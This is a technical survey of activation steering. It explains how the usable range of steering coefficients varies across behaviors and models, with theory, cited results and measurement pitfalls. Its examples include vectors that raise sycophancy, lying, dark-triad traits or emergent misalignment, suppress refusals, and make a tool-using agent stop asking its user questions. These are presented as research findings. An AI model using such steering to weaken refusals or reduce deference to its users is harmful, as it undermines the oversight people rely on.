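# How the usable range of steering coefficients varies across behaviors and model sizes

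## What a steering coefficient is and what counts as its usable window

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it is running, without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. It adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state so that the model, for instance, agrees with its user more often or refuses more requests. The vector is first multiplied by a signed number, the coefficient, which sets the strength and direction of the steering.

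The coefficient is hard to choose. Some behaviors respond well to a wide range of coefficients, while with others the text becomes incoherent before the behavior has changed much. A coefficient that suits one model can also be ten times too large for another of similar size.

### From contrasting answers to a vector

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer of the model computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in much of the early steering work, it has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token, so anything a program adds to the vector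 at a middle layer affects all later computation, including those probabilities.

Steering at a chosen layer follows a very short rule:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream, v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses this notation and also calls α the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

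Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed v from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A vector from one pair is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs instead. This method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), has been a standard one since.

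*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has a good example of such a pair. The behavior is a preference for small immediate rewards. A question offers 100 dollars after a week, labelled (A), or 10 dollars right now, labelled (B). The experimenter makes two copies of the question, one already answered with B and the other with A, runs both through the model, and records the residual stream at the answer letter. The copies differ by one token. Whatever the model represents about having taken the quick money is therefore in the difference between the two recordings, along with the duller difference between the letters themselves. If the impatient answer is A in about half of the questions and B in the rest, the letters cancel in the average and the behavior does not. With N pairs, and with h⁺ and h⁻ for the recordings that do and do not show the behavior,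 the vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The example comes from a study that used 250 pairs for each behavior and worked at layer 13. During generation, the program adds αv at every token position after the user's prompt. If a vector is built this way and not rescaled, a coefficient of 1 moves the residual stream by the average gap between the two kinds of answer.

### What happens as the coefficient rises

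Experimenters usually run a sweep, in which they test the same prompts at a series of coefficients. A second language model normally scores each output for the behavior and for coherence, meaning whether the text is fluent and consistent.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) swept steering coefficients on a Qwen model that worked as an agent and whose tools included asking the user a question. (Yap's vectors come from a trained classifier rather than a mean difference, but the program adds them in the same way.) Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. An autonomy vector at coefficient 2 cut the questions from 1.04 per scenario to 0.12 and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was about as large at 3. Above 5, the model made no tool calls in any scenario, which Yap counts as collapse;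 without steering, it made none in 38% of scenarios.

In ordinary conversation, a model steered with the largest coefficients in a sweep tends to repeat itself. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B toward a "Pacifist" role at coefficient 500 and then told it that water is a chemical element. The model's reply repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

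The behavior score often falls again at high coefficients because incoherent text also displays the target behavior poorly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as coefficients increased from 1 to 20, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence only fell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified transformer to derive rising and falling curves for the probabilities of single tokens.

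### Onset, breaking point and window

The onset is the smallest coefficient at which the behavior changes by a stated amount. The amount matters because scores also vary for reasons unrelated to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of refusal, requires the refusal rate to rise by 10 percentage points, because rewording the prompts alone could move it by 3 or 4. Its positive coefficients were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, so a reported onset of 5 means the true onset is above 3 and no higher than 5. A reported onset of 20 is less precise, since the true onset could be anywhere above 10 and up to 20.

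The breaking point is the coefficient beyond which coherence or capability falls below a stated limit. Researchers set this limit in different ways. *Look Before You Steer* counts an output as collapsed if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or is extremely improbable under the unsteered model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) accepts only coefficients that keep the average coherence score at 75 or more. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) sets the limit on capability, which can fall while the prose still reads well. Raj measures capability by accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with a capability budget (the largest loss the user will accept) of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

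The usable window is the range of coefficients between onset and breaking point. Positive and negative coefficients have separate windows, since pushing a model toward a behavior is a different task from pushing it away. Both ends of a window depend on the thresholds used to define them, so a window reported without its thresholds means little.

Yap's sweeps of one model include a wide window, a narrow one and an empty one. Autonomy steering works at 2 and 3 and collapses somewhere past 5. The deference vector, which oddly also made the model act more on its own, has a much narrower window. Added only while the model processed the prompt, it had a window one whole-number step wide, with a weak effect at 1 and a strong one at 2. At 3 the model stopped calling tools in 84% of scenarios.

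Persistence had no usable window, because coefficients large enough to have a clear effect also did damage. At coefficient 1, the change was too small to be statistically significant in Yap's test. Higher coefficients suppressed the model's questions to the user, but no other action replaced them, so the agent just did less.

How often windows are empty depends heavily on the limit. Raj tested four models on seven behaviors in both directions, for a total of 56 cases. Under the 1-point limit, 32 of them had no nonzero coefficient that both helped and stayed within the limit. That number fell to one under the 3-point limit and zero under the 5-point limit. The figure of 32 is probably somewhat too high. The smallest nonzero coefficient in the sweep was 0.5, so the sweep would have missed any window below that. Raj also requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to clear the limit.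 With around 1,500 questions per benchmark, sampling noise alone can use up most of a 1-point limit, and Raj concedes that some of the failures at this limit may reflect that caution more than real loss.

### Why raw coefficients cannot be compared

It would be natural to line up the windows from different studies and see which are widest. With raw coefficients this does not work, because the size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α. (The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

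Vector lengths differ between behaviors. Averaging the differences in a set of contrasting pairs gives a longer vector when they all point roughly the same way, because otherwise they partly cancel. Other methods of building vectors produce uneven lengths too. Yap's autonomy vector has length 10.58 and the deference vector 28.54, so a coefficient of 2 adds about 21 units in the first case and 57 in the second. Lengths can also differ enormously between models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracts vectors for single concepts from Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their average length is 4,664, and most of the paper's experiments multiply them by 4.

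Scaling every steering vector to length 1 makes the coefficient equal to the length of the vector added to the residual stream. Kelkar and colleagues do this, but they still had to sweep coefficients out to 5,000 in each direction for Gemma 2 27B and only to 500 for Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size. The ranges differ tenfold because Qwen's residual stream vectors are much shorter at the layer they steered, and an addition of length 500 that disrupts a short vector changes a long one only slightly.

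The effect of a coefficient also depends on the layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the stream's magnitude tends to grow with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) finds roughly exponential growth in every model it tests, at rates that differ even within one model family. The same vector at the same coefficient is therefore a weaker intervention, relative to the stream, in a late layer than in an early one.

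### Relative strength

The remedy is to divide by the length of the residual stream. Following Raj, relative strength is

η = |α| · m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r the mean length of the residual stream at that layer, measured without steering. (Raj first rescales all the behavior vectors at a layer to a common length, so one m serves for all of them.) Suppose the vector has length 10, the residual stream has mean length 100, and the coefficient is 2. Then η = 2 × 10 / 100 = 0.2, and the push is a fifth as long as the thing it pushes. At a deeper layer with r = 400, the same vector and coefficient would give only 0.05.

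Real values are close to these. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study that steers a vision-language model with emotion vectors, reports residual stream norms of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24 and vector norms of 33 to 59. A coefficient of 1 on such a vector gives an η of roughly 0.14. Reaching η = 1 would take a coefficient of about 7, which is seven times the contrast between emotional and neutral inputs that produced the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* excluded that scale in advance because it was expected to produce degenerate text.

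*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds the correction into its sweep by setting the coefficient as a fraction of each token's own activation length, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This is a little stricter than η, which uses an average length. The average is a fair summary in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, where *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds fairly uniform lengths. Lengths vary much more in Gemma models, so the same η gives pushes of rather different relative size from token to token.

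A second trap is that not every ratio in the literature is η. Yap gives the size of some pushes as multiples of the residual stream's root mean square, which produces large numbers, such as 12.8 for a tool-use vector at coefficient 3 and 10.2 for the deference vector. If Yap takes the root mean square over the stream's 2,048 entries, as is usual, dividing by √2048, or about 45, converts these to η values of about 0.28 and 0.23.

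At the larger of those two relative strengths, the model still produced coherent output in 74% of scenarios. At the smaller one, with the vector added at every position, it collapsed completely. This is not a clean test because the vectors act at different layers, but Yap seems right that how much steering a model tolerates depends on the direction of the vector as well as the strength. Relative strength lets us compare usable windows across vectors, but the windows can still differ.

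### The two questions

Usable windows differ between behaviors in the same model. Unequal vector lengths explain part of the spread in raw coefficients, but not why the window for autonomy has margin and the one for persistence has none.

Differences in units alone can make usable windows appear to vary between models, whether the models come from different families or are different sizes within one family. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured the length of the raw steering vector relative to that of the residual stream across the Qwen3 series. The ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 with no clear relation to model size, so a coefficient of 1 was more than twice as strong a push in some models as in others. With raw coefficients and a fixed layer, the steering effect seemed to grow steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter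 one. This trend also depended on the choice of score and on using the same layer and strength for every model, and correcting any one of these choices removed it.

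## Why the effect starts, peaks and breaks down at different strengths

The onset depends on how the behavior grows with steering strength, and the breaking point depends on how the damage to the text grows.

### How the behavior grows

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe steering as a change in how strongly a model leans toward a concept, such as a personality. They measure this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behavior. A probability of 50% is log-odds of 0, 90% is about 2.20, and 5% is about −2.94.

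Their model of steering, the belief model, is a straight line:

log-odds = a·m + b

Here m is the coefficient, written α in the steering rule. In the formula for relative strength, m is instead the length of the vector. The model's prior leaning, b, is the log-odds without steering, so a low baseline rate means a strongly negative b. The vector's pull, a, is the gain in log-odds per unit of coefficient.

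The line follows from assuming that each concept has its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others, and that a linear classifier can read from the residual stream how strongly the concept is present. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and converts it to a probability. Adding *m* copies of the concept's direction raises the sum by *m* times a constant, whatever the prompt. If the model's behavior depends on the same sum in the same way, the log-odds of the behavior rise linearly with *m*. Real steering vectors only approximate the concept's direction, so Bigelow and colleagues estimate *a* from data.

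Plotted as a probability, the line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens near 100%. In a hypothetical example, two behaviors each have a baseline rate of 5%, and their vectors have pulls of 2 and 0.5.

| | Pull a = 2 | Pull a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for 15% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Coefficient for 50% | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Coefficient for 90% | 2.6 | 10.3 |
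| Probability at coefficient 4 | 99% | 28% |

Suppose the text breaks down at a coefficient of 4 in both cases, and the user wants the behavior at least half the time. The first behavior then has a usable range from 1.5 to 4, while the second has none because it reaches that rate only at 5.9. Under a looser definition of onset, a rise of 10 percentage points, the second behavior has a usable range from 2.4 to 4, but it appears at most 28% of the time in that range.

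The coefficient needed to reach a given rate depends on the baseline as well as the pull. With a = 2 and a baseline of 0.1%, reaching 50% would take a coefficient of about 3.5, which leaves little room below 4. With a baseline of 30%, it would take about 0.4.

The baseline also distorts steerability when researchers measure it as the slope of a line fitted to probabilities. The slope of the sigmoid is a·p(1 − p), or 0.0475a at 5% and 0.25a at 50%. Over small coefficients, the same value of a therefore makes steering look about five times as strong for a behavior the model already shows half the time as for one it shows 5% of the time.

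Examples of the behavior in the prompt also shift the curve. The full belief model represents them with a third term, which is added to the other two and grows with the number of examples, at a slowing rate. If a handful of examples contributed 2 units of log-odds, the weaker vector in the table would reach 50% at a coefficient of 1.9 instead of 5.9, and the behavior would have a window that it lacks without the examples.

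### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personality traits that the model rarely shows. Three are the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two are forms of moral nihilism, one of them the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait, the model answers Yes or No to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. Yes matches the trait for half of the statements, and No matches it for the rest. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model, without using a judge.

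The experiments steered with CAA vectors at layer 12, using 33 coefficients from −10 to 10 and between 0 and 128 examples in the prompt. Each test of the formula left out a block of neighboring coefficients, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing block. Predictions and measurements correlated at r = 0.98, averaged over the five traits. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, and the formula worked about as well on Llama 3.1 70B.

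These correlations slightly overstate how well the formula predicts behavior. With many examples in the prompt, the behavior is close to its ceiling at any coefficient, so those cases are easy to predict. The fits also used only 29 of the 33 coefficients. Exactly 29 lie between −3 and 3, so the fits probably left out the most extreme ones. The formula also describes averages over 100 sampled prompts, which can hide much variation between individual prompts.

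*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time horizons, also found this shape. It fitted a sigmoid to each of 468 steering curves, with coefficients from 0 to 1, and the median R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) was 0.99999. Each fit has only two parameters, the curve's steepness and the coefficient at which it crosses 50%, which correspond to a and −b/a in the belief model. The median crossing point was 0.33 in one experimental condition and 0.47 in another.

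If a new setting changes only the model's prior leaning, the curve should shift sideways and keep its shape. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tests this by measuring the same steering in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools. For one Qwen 2.5 7B curve, the midpoint fell from a coefficient of 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent, while for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. A sideways shift described the change better than a vertical rescaling in all five curves that Pinto compared, but in three of them the upper part of the curve moved by a different amount than the lower part. So the steering's pull seems to depend on the setting too, and a coefficient calibrated in chat can be too weak or needlessly strong in an agent.

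Prompts within one setting also differ in how much steering they need. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, points out that each example needs some minimum strength to reach the target. If even one example needs more than the largest strength that keeps the text coherent, no single coefficient works for all of them. This applies to any model, so average scores can show a usable range even when some prompts have none.

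Bigelow and colleagues report that steering had no clear effect on behavior in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. They could not tell whether the problem was the vectors, how those models represent the concepts, or that the models hardly represent the concepts at all.

### Where the curve stops holding

In Llama 3.1 8B, the sigmoid holds for coefficients between about −3 and 3 for the dark-triad traits, but only between about −1.5 and 1.5 for moral nihilism. The next coefficients tested were 5 and 2, so the actual limits lie between 3 and 5 for the dark-triad traits and between 1.5 and 2 for moral nihilism. Past the limit, the probability of the answer that matches the trait drifts toward 50%, even when the prompt contains many examples. This limit marks where steering stops working as intended, but it is not strictly a breaking point because nobody scored the text for coherence.

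All five traits were tested with the same model, layer and question format, so the typical length of the residual stream should be nearly the same for all of them. The twofold difference in limits must therefore come mostly from the steering vectors.

Small coefficients move narcissism less than they move the other four traits, and its curve breaks down at a larger coefficient. Narcissism also needed more examples in the prompt before it appeared, so Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for this concept.

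Whether a weaker vector raises both ends of the window depends on why it is weak. If it is only shorter, both ends rise in proportion. A vector cut to a quarter of its length needs four times the coefficient to produce the same effects, good or bad. In the worked example, the pull of 2 would become 0.5 and the breaking point of 4 would become 16. The window would run from 5.9 to 16 instead of from 1.5 to 4. That is a wider range of coefficients but the same range of relative strengths.

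A vector can also be weak because it points partly in the wrong direction. Its length is unchanged and it does about as much damage per unit of coefficient, so the onset rises while the breaking point stays roughly the same. This is the second behavior in the table. Multiplying the pull by the breaking point helps tell the two cases apart, since it gives the total shift in log-odds available before the text fails. The result is 8 for both the strong vector and the shortened one, and 2 for the misdirected one.

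Shorter steering vectors did less damage to the text in *Creative Collision* (2026), which steered toward the personas of two film directors and toward mixtures of them. The two unit-length vectors point in different directions, so an equal mixture has a length of only about 0.80. At coefficients of 1.5 and above, the pure vectors gave the highest perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is), and mixtures stayed considerably more coherent.

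A direction that tolerates large coefficients still gains nothing if it points away from the behavior. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) set a limit on side effects and compared how much steering 14 directions could achieve within it. It predicted each direction's effect by multiplying the strength at which side effects reached that limit by the cosine of the direction's angle to the mean-difference vector. Across six combinations of concept and model, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted sizes were less accurate, and in Gemma they were consistently too low.

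For narcissism, both ends of the usable range moved, which fits a short vector. But narcissism also needed extra examples in the prompt, which fits a weak signal and has nothing to do with vector length. Both explanations are probably true, because if the model barely distinguishes narcissistic answers from others, averaging the contrasting pairs will give a short vector. Comparing the lengths of the five vectors would be an easy way to check.

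### What happens to single words

The belief model treats the behavior as a single event with one probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze individual tokens instead, which shows why a model steered too strongly keeps repeating a few words.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their theorems for a toy model with strong assumptions. The vocabulary is split into non-overlapping groups of equal size, one for each concept. Each context contains tokens from only one concept. The probability of a next token depends only on whether it belongs to that concept, and is higher if it does. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. It has no layers after the point of steering, only a single matrix that turns the context's vector into scores for the next token. They concede that the treatment of concepts is unrealistic, but it lets them work out the coefficient's effect exactly.

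Each token z gets a number M(z), which they call its log-odds. It is the token's average log-probability after the contexts that show the concept, minus its average after the contexts that do not. Tokens of the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below. Steering with coefficient α multiplies each token's original probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

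p(z | α) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

Take an invented vocabulary of three words, steered toward joy.

| Coefficient | "table" (M = −1) | "glad" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% | over 99.9% |

The probability of "glad" rises, peaks at about 52% near a coefficient of 1.7, and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average because it moves probability toward tokens with a high M. Each token starts to decline once the average exceeds its M, and tokens outside the concept peak before those inside it.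 Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability as the coefficient grows.

Unlike the probability of "glad", the concept's total probability (last column) only rises, because what "glad" loses goes to "ecstatic". The theorem for concepts gives the log-odds of the target concept as their unsteered value plus a term that grows with the coefficient, so the curve is again roughly S-shaped. This is close to the belief model, except that the pull is now the gap between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it. This gap changes as steering shifts probability between tokens. In the example it rises from 2.1 without steering to about 2.9 at a coefficient of 4, so a constant a is an approximation even in the toy model.

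The usable coefficients are in the middle rows. At a coefficient of 2, joy words dominate and the model can still produce more than one of them. At 4, the concept gains only another 9 percentage points, and most of the variety is gone.

### What steering costs

To measure damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average of the negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token in a text. Lower is better. For small coefficients, the theorem gives the increase as

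ΔCE ≈ ½·Var(M)·α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its cross-entropy, and the curve is flat there.

Near zero, the log-odds of the behavior shift in proportion to the steering coefficient, while the damage to the model's performance grows with the coefficient's square. This difference is a good reason for a usable range to exist. Cutting a small coefficient to a tenth keeps roughly a tenth of the shift in log-odds but does only a hundredth as much damage. As the coefficient increases, the damage catches up with the shift.

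The variance term also helps explain why vectors of the same length can do different amounts of damage. A vector does damage when it favors some likely tokens over others in ordinary text, where there is no reason to. If it raises the scores of all likely tokens equally, their probabilities do not change and it does no damage. Length also matters, because doubling the vector's length doubles every M and so quadruples the damage at a given coefficient.

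### Very large coefficients

A real transformer has more layers after the point of steering, and each normalizes its input vector, rescaling it to a standard length before using it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a separate result for this case, without the toy assumptions.

After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the original stream at the steered layer, the added vector αv, and the outputs of the later layers. The original stream does not depend on α, and the later layers' outputs stay bounded as α grows because normalization limits the size of their inputs. For a large enough α, αv is therefore much larger than the other two terms. The final normalization removes its length, so the model computes its next-token probabilities from the direction of αv alone, and the prompt no longer has any influence. Cross-entropy then levels off because the output distribution has stopped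 changing.

At a coefficient of 200, the most probable next tokens were still mostly related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "destruction" and "terror" for evil, and "superior" and "brilliant" for sycophancy. A model that picks from such a list at every step, regardless of what came before, produces strings of related words.

The same limit would explain why the yes-or-no tests of Bigelow and colleagues end at 50%. If the model gives the same answer to every question, it matches the trait on the half of the statements for which that answer is correct. Examples in the prompt cannot help, because the prompt no longer affects the answer.

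The theorem describes the end state but doesn't give the strength at which the text breaks down. The prompt stops affecting the output only when the added vector is much longer than the residual stream, at a relative strength well above 1. Yap's deference vector caused complete collapse at a relative strength of only about 0.23, so text can break down long before the prompt stops having an effect.

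### What held up in real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, through GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of several sizes, to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics.

The cross-entropy result held up best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy in every model followed a U-shaped curve around zero that flattened at large coefficients. The bumps in token probabilities also appeared across models, although in early layers the tokens that rose often had little to do with the concept. The toy model's account of which tokens dominate at large coefficients only partly held in real models. These tokens are the ones with the most extreme M when steering is applied at the final layer, but generally not when it is applied at middle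 layers, where most people steer.

The sigmoid predicted for concepts was the least reliable. At each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and steering at early layers gave erratic ones. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

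### Why judged scores fall again

In theory, the probability of a concept's tokens rises as the steering coefficient increases and then stays high, whereas the judged scores in *What Can We Actually Steer?* rose and then fell. Both can be true because a judge scores whole texts, including degenerate ones that no longer express the trait.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from utility by using two prepared answers to each question, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is how much more probable the first answer is than the second. Utility is the combined probability of the two answers, so it falls when the model becomes more likely to produce something else, such as gibberish. The probability of the answer that shows the concept is utility times preference, with preference expressed as that answer's share of the combined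 probability.

This product alone can make the behavior more frequent and then less frequent as the coefficient increases. Suppose that at a moderate coefficient the preference is 90% and the model stays on task 95% of the time. The behavior then appears in about 86% of outputs. If a higher coefficient raises the preference to 99% but only 30% of outputs are still on task, the behavior appears in about 30% of outputs, even though the preference has increased.

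Xu and colleagues measured both quantities on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Utility peaked near a coefficient of zero and declined on both sides. Preference rose in a straight line at first, as the belief model predicts, then bent and leveled off. To capture the bend they add a factor D(m), which they call validity:

log-odds of preference = (a·m + β)·D(m) + c

When D is 1, this reduces to the belief model, with β + c in place of b. D shrinks as the coefficient grows. The proposed reason is that a model's activations normally occupy a thin region of activation space, and steering moves them out of that region, which is the only one the later layers have learned to handle. How quickly D falls depends on the direction, since a vector that runs along the region keeps activations inside it at larger coefficients than one that cuts across it. This would explain why some vectors break the text at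 unusually low or high relative strengths. When D reaches zero, only c is left, and if c is also zero, the probability is 50%, which is where the curves of Bigelow and colleagues end up.

The fits are close, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters, because D has three for each sign of the coefficient. A formula that flexible would fit many smooth curves, so the close match only weakly supports the geometric explanation. The measure of utility is also crude, because it counts a good third answer as a failure.

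In some cases utility rose slightly at small coefficients before it fell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues claim that steering always hurts overall performance, but their proof assumes a perfectly trained model and measures performance on that model's training data, so it does not rule out a small gain on another task.

How far a judged score falls depends on the judge's instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A string of joyful words therefore counts as joy, and the score can stay high after the text has broken down. The same rule caused errors at low coefficients. When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of what should not count, removed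 most of this early rise. Other dips occurred because at some coefficients the most probable next token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

A low score can thus result from steering that is either too weak or too strong. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B had low misalignment scores both under weak steering, where its behavior had barely changed, and under strong steering, where many outputs were repeated formatting markers or nearly empty. The scores covered all 313 prompts, including those with incoherent outputs, so it was impossible to tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

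Fitting a sigmoid to such data can put the onset in the wrong place. In one of Pinto's experiments, with OLMo 2 7B as an agent, the response rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the text had collapsed. The fitted curve sloped downward, with its midpoint at 37.1, which implied that the agent needed a coefficient about 20 units higher than the same model in chat. The point where the response first crossed 50% implied the opposite, a coefficient about 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded the case from the analysis.

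## How to measure both ends of a window

To find a window, an experimenter sweeps the coefficient and scores both the behavior and the damage at each value. The experimenter then picks a coefficient between the onset and the breaking point and tests it on new data. Each step involves a choice that can shift an end of the window, sometimes so far that no usable coefficient is left.

### Scoring the behavior

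The test that takes the least compute needs no generated text. The experimenter gives the model a question with two prepared answers, (A) and (B), and reads the logits for the two letters, which are the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the answer that shows the behavior minus that of the other answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* averages this difference over the test questions at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarizes the curve as one steerability score. It also reports the share of questions on which steering lowers the difference, because the average can rise even when the difference falls on some questions.

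Raj turns the same two logits, z⁺ and z⁻, into a two-choice probability:

π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

The log-odds of π equal the logit difference, so for a single question the two measures carry the same information, but they can give different onsets. A gain of one logit raises π from 5% to 12.5%, or from 50% to 73%. Both changes meet an onset threshold of one logit, but only the second meets a threshold of 10 percentage points.

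Neither score can locate the breaking point, since both leave out everything the model might write other than the two letters. A vector can also do well on a multiple-choice test simply by favoring a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original letters, steering moved the score 4.63 units toward the target answer. After the reassignment, the target's old letter still gained 3.00 to 4.13 units, while the score for the answer with the target meaning changed by −0.97 to 2.18 units. A sweep with the original letters could therefore show an early onset for a behavior the vector hardly controls. Balancing the letters across the contrasting pairs, as CAA experiments usually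 do, should remove much of this problem.

Judging free text costs more than scoring multiple-choice answers, but it is closer to how people use models and can give the opposite result. Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B and 13B with both methods. Hallucination rose in both tests. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on written ones. With the sycophancy vector, the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 while the judged score rose by 1.11. The two tests used different scales and coefficients, so only the signs of these changes can be compared. The sycophancy vector therefore has an onset only in the judged test. Raj found that steering chosen on multiple-choice questions carried over to free text for sycophancy but only partly for refusal.

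A judge model's scores need to be checked against human scores. The three judges that Gao and colleagues used agreed closely with human scores on 180 responses (r = 0.93). In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a similar check, and their automatic judge failed it with an F1 score of 0.56. An unreliable judge adds noise to every point of the sweep, and one that consistently scores too high lowers the measured onset.

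### Scoring the damage

Perplexity is a popular measure of damage, but researchers use the term for two different tests. In the first, a language model scores the steered model's output, which helps detect incoherent text. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found perplexities above 2,400 after steering a Qwen2.5 model so strongly that Chinese words appeared in its output.

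The same test misses repetitive text, because a word becomes easy to predict once it has been repeated many times. In the emotion study, a tenfold increase in strength lowered the perplexity of Gemma 3 1B's output from 39.8 to 25.1 while the text collapsed into repeated words. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) discards text whose perplexity is more than ten times the unsteered level. One of its steered Qwen3 1.7B models wrote little except "singular and singularly", yet the perplexity of that text was only 1.15 times the unsteered level. Scoring it with a second, independent model gave almost the same ratio, 1.13. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already found that perplexity did not track coherence in steered text, and attributed this to repetition. A breaking point based on this kind of perplexity can be far too high.

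In the second test, the steered model predicts a fixed text by human writers, usually from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Loops cannot improve this score. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used it on vectors meant to suppress fabrication. Here are the perplexities for two of them, which differ in the tokens that supplied the activations:

| Coefficient | Vector from the last prompt token | Vector from the response tokens |
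|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.23 | 7.99 |
| −1 | 7.28 | 48.17 |
| −1.5 | 13.85 | 276 |

With a limit of 10, the first vector breaks between −1 and −1.5, and the second between −0.5 and −1. Vectors from response tokens did worse at both ends of the window, since they also steered less effectively.

Simple counts can catch the loops that perplexity misses. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) sets limits on repeated words and phrases, such as a repetition rate below 0.2 for four-word sequences. *Selective Steering* (2026) combines perplexity with a repetition count, a check for characters from foreign scripts and a measure of how much the text compresses.

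A judge's coherence score covers most of these failures at once. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods by the trait score each one reaches at a coherence of exactly 80 out of 100, interpolating between the nearest coefficients. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, accept settings that keep at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence. But when they steered Llama 3.3 70B with a fixed coefficient that met this rule, its scores still fell on all three of their capability benchmarks, so a coherence check can miss lost ability. Under compassion steering, replies also became less coherent and more repetitive over ten turns of conversation, so a breaking point measured on single replies may be too high for a chat.

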